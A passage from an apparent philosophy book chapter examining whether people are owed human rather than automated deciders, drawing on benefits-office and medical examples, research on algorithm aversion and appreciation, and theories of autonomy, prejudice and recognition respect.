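In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, another chapter of the book, Rubel, Castro and Pham ask what information people can claim about decisions that affect them. They start with two American cases. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a company's automated background check confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who had been charged with a drug offence. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but a screening program reported to the manager of her building that he had a disqualifying criminal record. The report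 didn't include any details of the record, and the manager turned him away.

Taylor needed to know that the checks mixed up people with common names before she could warn the next employer or supply a better report of her own. Rubel and his colleagues call this ability to act effectively on one's values *practical agency*. They argue that people have a claim to information about a system if it has restricted what they can do in an important part of their lives and the information would help them correct or reduce the effects.

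Arroyo also had a claim based on *cognitive agency*, the ability to understand and interpret one's own situation. Even if nothing could have changed the manager's mind, Arroyo had an interest in knowing that an automated check had kept her son out and that it took no account of his condition. A kind lie can wrong someone similarly, by preventing her from seeing her life as it is, even if she would have done nothing differently. This claim usually requires less technical detail than Taylor's, since a person can make sense of a decision without knowing enough to overturn it. Other considerations, such as the burden of providing the information, can outweigh either claim, and neither covers trivial matters like song recommendations.

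Machines can meet much of this demand, for example by giving a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change in the facts that would have changed the result. Suppose the disability benefit requires 12 points and a claimant scores 10. The office can tell her that she would have qualified with two more points for difficulty preparing meals. If the office used a machine-learning model instead of a points formula, it could look for such changes by altering one answer at a time and running the model again. It can't rerun a caseworker's decision this way, and the caseworker may misremember what swayed her.

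An explanation can be clear and useful and still reveal a bad reason. If the office told a claimant that she would have been paid had she lived in a different postcode, she would know what to change and would have every right to be angry. Explanations therefore help people apply the endorsement test but can't replace it. Rubel and his colleagues point out that we are used to the limits of human judgement and may find an algorithm's faults harder to recognise. A claimant who meets a tired, impatient caseworker knows what may have gone wrong. This is a real advantage for human deciders, but it depends on people's familiarity with human faults rather than on the decider being human, so it may shrink as people learn how automated systems fail.

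Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that a system's guidance can be appropriate even when the system is too complex for anyone to explain a particular result. He distinguishes *knowing conformity*, in which we follow guidance and understand what justifies it, from *mere conformity*, in which we only know what to do. A child who avoids a hot stove stays safe whether she understands burns or is just obeying her parents. Similarly, a bank manager can follow an algorithm's advice about which businesses will repay a loan without knowing why it sorts them as it does. If we refused all guidance we didn't fully understand, we would have to give up much of medicine, because patients rely on expertise they have no time to acquire.

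Ferreira assumes that the process works, and he concedes that people who don't understand it will extrapolate badly. A manager who notices that the algorithm considers customer reviews may give them far too much weight. Some algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate the disease with rulers, because doctors more often place rulers beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Ferreira also accepts that conformity alone isn't enough where the purpose of a process includes understanding, as in education and perhaps in legal judgements.

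This exception limits how far his argument supports the benefits office. The bank manager wants to make good loans and can judge the algorithm by its record. An applicant whom the bank refuses wants to know whether it made a mistake about her and what she could do differently, and she can't learn either from an excellent average record. Ferreira gives the office a good reply to the complaint that its staff cannot follow the system's reasoning, but no reply to the woman who asks why she has just lost her benefit.

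### A chance to contest

A claimant who knows why the office refused her may still be unable to do anything about it. Rubel and his colleagues argue that when a system seriously affects people's lives, they have a claim to correct false information in it as well as to know about it. Houston's schools used teacher scores similar to Washington's and refused to correct clerical errors in them. Correcting one would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which was expensive and would have changed every other teacher's report. One of the companies that held false information about Catherine Taylor had a policy of never changing its records when people reported inaccuracies.

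Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, go further and treat contesting a diagnosis as the purpose of explaining it. They think a patient should be able to challenge the data the AI used, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the AI and the doctors. They list thirteen pieces of information to support such challenges. Some are general, such as how testers measured the system's accuracy. Others are specific to the patient, such as the main indicators behind the diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration. Not every patient needs all thirteen, but doctors should always tell a patient that they have used an AI's advice.

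A hospital can provide every item on the list without revealing the model's internal workings, so contestability requires less than some accounts of explainability do. Ploug and Holm also deny that requiring it means holding AI to a higher standard than doctors. Patients can reasonably ask a doctor what she based her diagnosis on and what else it might be.

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that when a patient challenges an AI diagnosis, another AI system rather than a human could give the second opinion, provided that it is independent of the first. Otherwise it might repeat the first system's mistakes, as might happen with employers whose systems share training data.

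Even an independent system might be unable to consider what the claimant wants to say. Perhaps her seizures happen only at night and the form has no question about nights. A program that accepts only the form's answers would reach the same result however often she appealed, whereas a caseworker could listen to her and change the decision. A system that accepts a free written account might also be able to do this, while a caseworker bound by the form could not. The claimant needs a reviewer, human or not, who can consider facts that nobody foresaw and has the power to act on them. Many offices today may have to employ people for this.

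### Freedom from manipulation

A *nudge* is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or much changing the incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that large-scale data analysis has made such influence far more powerful. Unlike a speed bump, which slows every driver, even an ambulance driver, Google Maps tracks each driver, suggests a route, and suggests a new one as soon as the driver ignores it. Yeung calls these personal, constantly updated nudges *hypernudges*, and a single one can reach millions of people at once.

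She objects that many nudges exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, which treats them as something less than rational beings who can run their own affairs. A nudge may also serve someone else's ends. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to find out whether emotions spread from one person to another.

Yeung distinguishes hypernudging, which leaves the choice to the person being nudged, from automated decisions, such as a computer's rejection of a loan application. The danger of manipulation is therefore greatest where a human remains the decider, so keeping humans in charge doesn't remove it. The benefits system cannot manipulate a claimant merely by rejecting her claim, but the office can manipulate her before or after the decision.

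Suppose that half of the 18 wrongly rejected claimants would appeal and win. The office then tests thousands of versions of its refusal message and sends each person the one most likely to make her give up. If this prevents two-thirds of the appeals, only three people get their money instead of nine, and 15 go without. The office has failed the autonomy condition, even though the system's decisions are as accurate as before, every letter may be literally true, and everyone still has the right to appeal. It would fail just as clearly if it trained caseworkers to discourage people over the telephone, although the caseworkers would probably be slower and less consistent.

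Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest, as a simple safeguard, that any nudge should be one its makers could openly admit to and people could accept. They also think that whether recommendations are manipulative depends on how much they influence people, in how many areas of life, and whether they are secret. On this view, continuous and personal recommendations aren't necessarily manipulative. For example, a message reminding each claimant of her own appeal deadline would be personal but harmless.

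Influence can also threaten autonomy when it is meant kindly, as when AI systems restrict or steer people for their own supposed good (Hofmann 2026, *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*). Suppose a patient tries to refuse a life-saving treatment. It would be *soft paternalism* for a hospital's program to check that she understands the consequences, and *hard paternalism* for it to block her refusal even though she does. Only hard paternalism overrides an autonomous choice. Soft paternalism may even protect her autonomy, which Hofmann says depends on understanding, competence and acting voluntarily.

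Hofmann observes that algorithmic paternalism seems peculiar because it has no "pater", nobody who intends to act as a parent. A patient can't ask a program whose interests it serves, as she could ask a paternalistic doctor, and it may serve the hospital's budget or the vendor's profits. This makes the paternalism harder to detect, but somebody chose what the program should promote, and the patient can demand an answer from the hospital that installed it. Hofmann accepts that AI can also support autonomy, by informing people about more options and revealing when others are steering them.

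### When someone asks for a human decider

So the people responsible for a machine can, with effort, ensure that its decisions come with usable reasons, can be challenged and don't involve manipulation. Suppose the office's system meets these conditions, and a competent claimant knows that it makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker but still asks for a caseworker. Does respect for her autonomy require the office to agree?

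When a patient refuses an operation, she is the decider. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a study of AI in a British clinical pathway, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run, and it is less clear whether a patient could refuse to let an AI analyse her slides. By refusing, she would be choosing who makes a judgement that she can't make herself.

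Ploug and Holm have defended a right of this sort. On their view, patients may insist that physicians alone diagnose them and plan their treatment, but they can't require the hospital to do without AI equipment altogether. They now think the best justification for the right is political, because it lets patients act on their concerns about the role of AI in future society, as long as those concerns are rational and the patients could defend them in public debate.

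This restriction is awkward because a hospital doesn't ask whether a Jehovah's Witness has publicly defensible reasons for refusing blood, and it would be strange to demand better reasons from patients who refuse software. The justification also seems to rest on a citizen's share in shaping society rather than on her control over her own life. We could bring it closer to individual autonomy by comparing her to a vegetarian, who may not expect to change the meat industry but doesn't want to take part in it.

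Ploug and Holm themselves see three weaknesses in the right to refuse. A patient who refuses can avoid an AI's mistakes but not correct them, and she loses the benefits of AI. As those benefits grow, people may also give up the right in order to get them. Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion, which has none of these drawbacks but doesn't satisfy a patient who wants no machine involved. Ploug and his co-authors have since called for several rights together, including rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025).

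Other writers doubt that autonomy supports so much. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue that patients who don't want their doctor to consult a large language model have no unrestricted right to choose what she uses to help her think. They suggest that such an objection is more like objecting to a trainee's participation than refusing a treatment. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes part in their care, but no unlimited power to choose the team.

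Temsah and his colleagues distinguish a *negative claim*, that the hospital should keep an unwanted system away from the patient, from a *positive claim*, that it should provide staff and time for an alternative. The negative claim is strongest when it protects something specific, such as medical records that would otherwise go to an outside company, or the safety of a patient whose ethnic group was barely represented in the model's data. The positive claim is weaker because other people may have to pay for it. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a reasonable alternative, so a hospital that honours only the negative claim may leave the patient with neither the system nor an alternative.

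In the benefits office nearly every request for a human is a positive claim. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claimants ask for a caseworker and that their claims are typical, so 60 are valid. With the error rates we have assumed, the results would be:

| The 200 claims | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 6 | 3.6 |
| Invalid claims wrongly granted | 4 | 2.4 |

On average the requests lead to 2.4 more wrongful rejections. The people rejected knew the risk and accepted it, which makes these rejections much easier to justify than the twelve extra that would follow if the office gave everyone a caseworker. Taxpayers pay for the additional wrongful payments and the salaries. If the office already employs caseworkers and the cost is small, everyone could reasonably endorse a rule that lets claimants choose. If the requests took caseworkers away from appeals, so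 that other disabled people waited months for their money, those people could reasonably object. The choice may also attract claimants who know they don't qualify, since caseworkers more often pay them by mistake.

Demanding a particular official is a further step. A claimant might ask for Mrs Lee because she is known to be generous. Nobody could reasonably endorse a general right to choose a lenient judge of one's own case, because the decision is supposed to be impartial between the claimant and the people who pay. The claimant can object to an official who has a grudge against her, but that complaint is about unfair treatment, and it would apply equally to a biased program.

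### Does the request refute the principle?

Suppose that some requests for a human do bind the office. Let M(*x*, *s*) mean that decider *x* meets the standard when deciding about subject *s*. If Anna has asked for a caseworker and the office could easily provide one, we have

> M(caseworker, Anna), but not M(system, Anna),

even if both would grant her claim on the same day. The principle of conditional agential relevance applies only when both deciders meet the standard. Here one doesn't, so Anna's case is outside its scope, and the office has a moral reason to choose the caseworker because she is human. The decider's identity has come back in through the autonomy condition.

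A critic could say that this concedes too much, because if we count every wish about the decider as a demand of autonomy, the principle gives way whenever anyone objects to a machine. It would never be false, but an office could hardly ever use it to justify ignoring an objection.

The danger is real, but it can be avoided by limiting which requests are binding. A person's right to govern her own life doesn't entitle her to whatever she wants from other people. Anna's request concerns her own claim, she understands what she may lose by it, and granting it places little burden on others. If she demanded that no claimant's case go to the system, she would be trying to govern other people's lives as well as her own, and the office could refuse. It could also refuse if assigning her a caseworker would seriously harm others.

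Honouring the request within those limits applies the principle rather than refuting it. As in Häyry's theory, the decider's identity matters here only because of the claimant's choice. Another claimant, Ben, may find it humiliating to describe his incontinence to a stranger and prefer a computer, and his request has the same force as Anna's. The office doesn't have to share Anna's reasons, just as doctors can honour a refusal of a blood transfusion without accepting the doctrine behind it. It is a separate question whether some of these reasons are prejudices that an office should not accommodate.

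Anna may find this answer unsatisfying. She may believe that a human ought to decide about her, but the office treats that conviction as it would treat Ben's opposite preference, because the principle protects her choice whether or not she is right.

The disagreement is clearest when a claimant never asks for a caseworker. Carl doesn't care who decides his claim, and the system grants it within a day. Someone who believes people are owed a human decision must say the office wronged him, or at least left something out. According to the principle, it did neither, provided it told him he could ask for a caseworker.

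## Prejudices in favour of human deciders

The benefits office can honour Anna's request for a caseworker without asking why she made it. Her reasons matter more when someone uses preferences like hers to argue about policy. If most people want humans to make such decisions, that may look like evidence that humans should, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the preference comes from.

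We call a preference a *prejudice* if its holder keeps it after we have removed every difference she can cite as a reason for it. Suppose Anna says caseworkers explain refusals better, and the office improves the system's letters until they are just as clear. She then says a caseworker would notice a mistake on her form, and the office makes the system just as good at noticing mistakes. If she runs out of differences and still wants the caseworker, her preference is a prejudice. Ben's preference for the computer is also a prejudice if he keeps it when no stranger would read about his incontinence either way.

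The caseworker is a person, and the office cannot remove that difference. If Anna says that only a person should judge a person, she has given a reason, though she still has to show that being judged by a person has real value. The definition of prejudice covers only people who have no such answer.

It also leaves out most people who distrust a new system, because they don't know how well it works. Suppose the office says that its system rejects 6 per cent of valid claims. A claimant thinks this is probably true, but that there is a one-in-five chance that the system is faulty and rejects 40 per cent. She should expect it to reject 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 40 = 12.8 per cent, which is worse than the caseworkers' 10 per cent. On these figures, she should expect the caseworkers to reject fewer valid claims whenever the chance of a fault is above about 12 per cent. Preferring them is then a reasonable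 default, but she should revise it if the evidence changes. If the office shows her a year of independent tests and she believes them, she needs another reason to keep preferring the caseworkers.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human decider to an algorithm even when one knows the algorithm performs as well or better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments to find out when it arises. In one, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real former students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and learned how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their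 bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's in ten more cases, at a dollar for each close answer.

Participants would have earned 1.78 dollars on average by betting on the model and 1.38 by betting on their own predictions. But those who had seen the model make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The same pattern appeared in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

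Many of these participants seem to have been prejudiced. The model's mistakes are not a difference that favours the humans, who made bigger ones. Perhaps the participants thought that a person learns from mistakes and a formula does not, but that would hardly explain another of the experiments, in which people chose between the model and a stranger who had already made the predictions. The prejudice does not seem to have been against algorithms in general, since participants who had never seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in it much more than seeing larger mistakes reduced confidence in the humans.

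This matters for the benefits office because people will hear about the system's errors. A newspaper that reports each of the 18 wrongful rejections could turn claimants against a system they would otherwise have accepted, even if it also reports the caseworkers' 30 wrongful rejections. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. It proposes letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly, which makes them more willing to use it.

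### Decisions about life, liberty and health

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies on moral decisions, rather than forecasts such as a student's marks. In one, people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a given decider to make parole decisions. A committee of experts and community representatives averaged 3.42, and a supercomputer 1.80. Participants may have expected the computer to decide badly, especially as the description of parole mentioned remorse and victims' emotional testimony. Other studies therefore told participants the outcome. When a doctor chose a risky operation for an injured child and the child recovered, the doctor averaged 3.43. A computer that made the same choice with the same result averaged 2.71.

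One good outcome doesn't prove that a decider is reliable, so the most useful of the studies gave success rates. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 75, 72 per cent chose the computer. The first result shows that most people preferred the doctor but not how strongly, because even a slight preference would settle a choice between equals. The 28 per cent of the second group who still chose the doctor are more striking, because they accepted 20 more failures in every 100 cases, unless they didn't believe the figures.

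People noticed accuracy much less when they couldn't compare deciders. In a version where each participant read about only one decider, raising its success rate from 75 to 95 per cent made no significant difference to how acceptable people found it.

Bigman and Gray think people prefer human deciders partly because they see machines as unable to think or feel fully. Participants who thought the computer had less of a mind also tended to find its decisions less acceptable. The researchers then gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, which didn't make people significantly more willing to let it decide. But few people were convinced that it had feelings, and its perceived capacity for feeling rose only from 1.14 to 1.95 on a five-point scale.

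In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a comparable human and would pay less for it. They propose that this is due to *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personal, when a doctor made the final decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

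Sometimes this worry is justified. If a claimant has seizures only at night, a form with no question about nights won't record them. But the worry can't be justified for everyone. If the system wrongly rejects 6 per cent of valid claims, the claimants' individual risks average 6 per cent, so they can't all be above average. Many people seem to wrongly believe that their own risk is, since they don't have the same worry about other patients, who presumably feel just as special.

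The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?* reports that people preferred a human provider even at a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. However, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined three experiments in which participants compared the two on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Whenever the AI was more accurate, the average score was between 4.64 and 5.97. People were less keen on a superior AI than on an equally superior human, but they still preferred it to the worse human.

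In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that people weigh having a human against accuracy and price. When accuracy varied only from 81 to 87 per cent, having a human counted slightly more than accuracy did. So the preference seems strong enough to outweigh a few percentage points of accuracy but, for most people, not a large gap.

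### The hope of charming the decider

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked about 120 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI program would. On average, participants expected the program to be more impartial, with a mean rating of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (manager more impartial) to +10 (program more impartial). Yet 76.7 per cent preferred the manager. They also thought that the manager would give them a better chance, and one of them complained that a machine doesn't take charm into account.

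In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial program and a human with a known bias. When the bias favoured them, 63 per cent chose the human, but only 19 per cent did when it went against them. When they knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63 per cent chose the program. The description guaranteed that the program was impartial, but applicants to the British medical school could not have relied on such a guarantee.

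Most of these people were not prejudiced under the definition, because they cited a difference and their choices changed when it did. But their reason cannot support a general rule. If ten people apply for one job, their chances average 10 per cent whoever decides, so a manager cannot give all of them a better chance. An applicant who hopes to charm the manager wants an advantage over the other nine, who could hardly endorse a rule that gave it to her.

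### When a person and a machine do the same thing

People also judge human and machine deciders differently after the event. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 5,904 people in the United States read about acts such as a driving accident or a biased hiring decision. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either a human or a machine had acted, in otherwise identical stories. They judged machines mostly by the harm they did, but also considered intentions when judging humans. They excused humans more readily for accidents and judged machines more harshly for physical harm. They judged humans more harshly for unfairness, and also gave them more credit for correcting a biased decision.

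A general prejudice against machines would not produce this pattern. The pattern is also partly reasonable, because a driver has intentions that we can assess and a car may have none. But it could still do damage, because a hospital that expects more anger over a machine's mistakes than over a doctor's has an incentive to keep the doctor, even if more patients die. Hidalgo and his colleagues stress that they describe how people judge machines, not how people should.

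Some of the differences are hard to connect with any principle. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked Chinese students about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one. On a 100-point scale, the students gave an AI program 44 points of blame and a railway worker 32, whether or not the decider diverted the trolley. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, the students' judgments of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. Someone who believed only humans should make life-and-death decisions ought to have objected to the AI in both cases.

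*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of the decider's identity. Participants repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers varied whether the partner was a human or a bot and, separately, which one they told participants it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants were told that their partner was a bot, although only the label had changed. Even here, a player might give a reason for treating bots differently, since cheating a bot presumably hurts nobody.

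### Human reasoning without a human

People who ask for a human decider may want something that humans usually provide, such as familiar reasoning. For *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between three kinds of AI, all described as equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A majority chose the last kind in five of 16 areas, including bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. For weather forecasts, many had no preference.

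The survey suggests that people want human deciders partly because they want reasoning they can recognise and check. If so, a better machine could provide it, and those who now prefer caseworkers for this reason are not prejudiced. The survey doesn't measure algorithm aversion, however, because none of the options was a human.

Other recent work also finds that people care about more than the source of a judgement. *People trust human nurses more than AI, but the intuitiveness of the advice matters most* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study whose participants found nurses' health advice more credible than AI's, but often cared more about whether the advice seemed intuitive. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that patients will accept AI that performs well, but are far more comfortable if a human oversees it. That oversight may lead to worse decisions, because people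 often made a good system's results worse in the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled.

### Trusting the machine too much

In many situations people prefer the algorithm to begin with. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, even when the task was to predict romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

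These results fit those of Dietvorst and his colleagues better than the two names suggest, since participants in their studies also had more confidence in the model before they saw it err. Both groups found people reluctant to give up their own judgement. When neither option is one's own judgement, practical benefits seem to matter a good deal. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), consumers often chose the algorithm and cared even more about what they stood to gain or lose with each decider than about its accuracy. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that more than a billion people use Google Maps, though many of them may be wary of algorithms in medicine.

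Trust in a machine can be as badly founded as distrust. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some heard six people secretly working for the researchers agree on an answer that most Russians would reject. Others heard the same answer from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI's. When the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, it had much more influence, swaying people nearly as much as the six humans did. The voice was a set of recordings with no AI behind it, so its influence cannot have come from any skill in moral reasoning.

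Fluent medical advice has a similar effect. Digital Health Insights reports that both doctors and laypeople tended to rate AI's answers as highly accurate, although people without medical training usually can't spot subtle errors in them. In the benefits office, this creates the opposite danger to algorithm aversion. A claimant who would have challenged a caseworker's curt refusal may accept a wrong refusal from the system because its explanation is polished, and a caseworker may approve it for the same reason.

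### The double-standard charge

People often object that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues asked whether this objection applies a double standard. Nobody can see how a judge reaches a decision either. She can give reasons, but people are often unaware of what influenced them and sincerely offer explanations they made up afterwards. We normally accept an explanation in terms of her beliefs and goals, and don't ask for an account of her brain. Zerilli and his colleagues argued that algorithms should have to provide the same kind of explanation, but not a deeper one.

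Psychological evidence supports part of the charge of prejudice. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they find it hard to understand and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. Someone who rejects an AI for being opaque but trusts an equally opaque doctor is relying on a difference that doesn't exist.

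But some differences could justify asking more of a program than of a person. A flaw in a program can affect every claim in the country, while a caseworker's odd habit affects only her own files. We are also more familiar with people's faults than with a program's. And an office can rerun a program with one fact changed, which it can't do with a caseworker's decision, so it is fair to ask for that check only from the program.

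Anyone who gives these reasons should apply them consistently. If they worry that one flaw will affect every claim, a rulebook that thousands of caseworkers must follow needs the same scrutiny as software. The reasons also support checking a system thoroughly before and during its use, which doesn't always require anyone to explain its inner workings. If the office rejects the system as too opaque and returns the claims to caseworkers who decide by intuition, the decisions will be no easier to understand.

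### A debunking argument

If people's preference for human deciders comes from sources like these, it may tell us nothing about who should decide. A *debunking argument* tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from:

1. People think that humans should decide because of psychological influences such as a low tolerance for machines' mistakes.
2. These influences would lead people to think so whether or not there were a moral reason for humans to decide.
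3. If we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that we hold it is no evidence for it.
4. Therefore, the fact that people think that humans should decide is no evidence that they should.

The experiments give some support to the claim about causes, but that support is easy to exaggerate. Most show that an influence changes average ratings, not that it explains why any particular person believes what she does. Bigman and Gray's evidence about minds is mainly correlational, and changing the machine's apparent mind did not change people's views. Most participants were also Americans responding to short imaginary stories. An older person who objects to Australia's home-care algorithm after living with its decision may have quite different reasons.

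The second premise is weaker, because only some of the influences are clearly unrelated to moral reasons. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, people judged the same choice less moral when the robot that made it looked human. The hope of charming a manager is an equally poor guide to who should decide. But the thought that machines have no feelings may be relevant. If David Hume was right that moral judgement depends on sentiment, a decider without feelings may lack something that matters. Calling this influence irrelevant assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Impatience with machines' mistakes may also be justified, since a mistake by a shared system is more likely to be repeated in other offices.

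The third premise seems right, but it concerns only whether the fact that people hold a belief is evidence for it. If a child believes that the earth is round only because her favourite cartoon character says so, her belief is no evidence that it is, but there is plenty of other evidence. Similarly, explaining why most people want human deciders does not weaken any argument that a philosopher can give for having them.

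Debunking arguments apply to intuitions in favour of AI deciders as well as to those against them. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) presented 804 people with cases in which an AI had flagged a suspicious pattern, such as a loan manager rejecting unusually many same-sex couples. People's trust in the AI and their view of its fairness depended partly on whether its verdict suited their politics. So the feeling that nothing would be lost if the system decided may also come from enthusiasm for technology or from liking the results.

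The argument therefore succeeds against an appeal to opinion polls. A minister whose only defence of human caseworkers is that most voters want them has shown what voters prefer, but not that the preference is justified. The argument doesn't refute anyone who can say what a human decider adds.

### Whether the distress of the prejudiced counts

Suppose that Anna can give no reason for wanting a caseworker, but lies awake because a computer will decide her claim. Her distress is as real as it would be if she had an excellent reason. A standard based on well-being apparently has to count that distress, so her prejudice could itself create a reason to use human deciders, even though she can't give one.

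The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some preferences should not count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern what one gets oneself, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their support gives the swimmers' interests extra weight. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting, which violates the utilitarian principle of counting everyone equally.

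H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that nothing is counted twice, because the non-swimmer's preference is his own and leaving it out means ignoring him. Hart seems right about the pool. Dworkin has a better case when the external preference is that some people should matter less. A utilitarian who lets a racist's wishes reduce what Black people get gives weight to a view that contradicts the equality on which utilitarianism rests.

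The distinction makes a large difference in the benefits office example. Suppose that a million citizens who will never claim the benefit dislike the idea of computers deciding claims, and that each would pay a dollar to prevent it. If each wrongful rejection does as much harm as losing 10,000 dollars, the twelve extra wrongful rejections by caseworkers do 120,000 dollars' worth of harm. The citizens' mild disapproval, at a million dollars, is more than eight times as large. Dworkin would not count the million dollars. Häyry would reach the same verdict, but because the citizens' peace of mind is a less basic need than a disabled person's rent. Those who side with Hart have to accept that the disapproval outweighs the harm or find another way to limit how much it counts.

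Anna's preference is personal, since it concerns her own claim. Dworkin was suspicious of some personal preferences too. A white student who wants white classmates may want them only because he looks down on Black people. For the same reason, the office should not indulge a claimant who refuses to deal with a Black caseworker. But Anna's prejudice is against computers and insults no one, so the office can accommodate her on the same terms as a claimant with better reasons.

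Her distress therefore counts, but usually not for much. It may settle the choice between two deciders that do equally well, and if it is bad enough to make her ill, it affects a basic need. It may also fade. Consumers in *Worse Than Human?* tended to stick with whichever decider was the default, which suggests that people are attached to caseworkers partly because they already have them. The office can reasonably treat part of the distress as a temporary effect of switching, and reduce it by publishing the system's results and letting claimants talk to someone about them. It must not sign the system's letters with a caseworker's name, even if that would ease her distress, because deceiving a claimant about who decided takes away some of her control over her own affairs.

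## Dignity and being judged by another person

Anna may say that only a person should judge another person. If she is right, it matters who decides even when all the effects are the same, and the principle of conditional agential relevance is false.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a claim like Anna's for decisions with high stakes. She holds that leaving such a decision to a machine can itself be an injustice, even if human experts agree that the machine decided correctly. Her argument is roughly this:

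1. When a decision puts someone's life, liberty or health at stake, we owe that person recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect then requires someone who understands what the decision means for this person's life and takes it on as their own.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. Therefore, if we leave the decision to a machine, the person goes without respect that we owe them, even if the decision is right.

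In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. *Appraisal respect* means thinking highly of someone's character or conduct, and people can earn it to different degrees. *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to someone's standing as a person when deciding how to treat them. A judge may have no appraisal respect for a man who robs pensioners, but she owes him as much recognition respect as anyone else, so she may not humiliate him or ignore his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that most modern discussions respond to Kant, who thought that every person has dignity, a worth that does not depend on merit or usefulness.

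Few people would deny that we owe defendants and patients this kind of respect, but Susienka adds a requirement that is not in Darwall's definition. She thinks that when a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, someone who appreciates what is at stake should both make the decision and communicate it face to face. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". Such decisions usually weigh on the people who make them, and she thinks we would have reason to worry about a judge who was unmoved by them.

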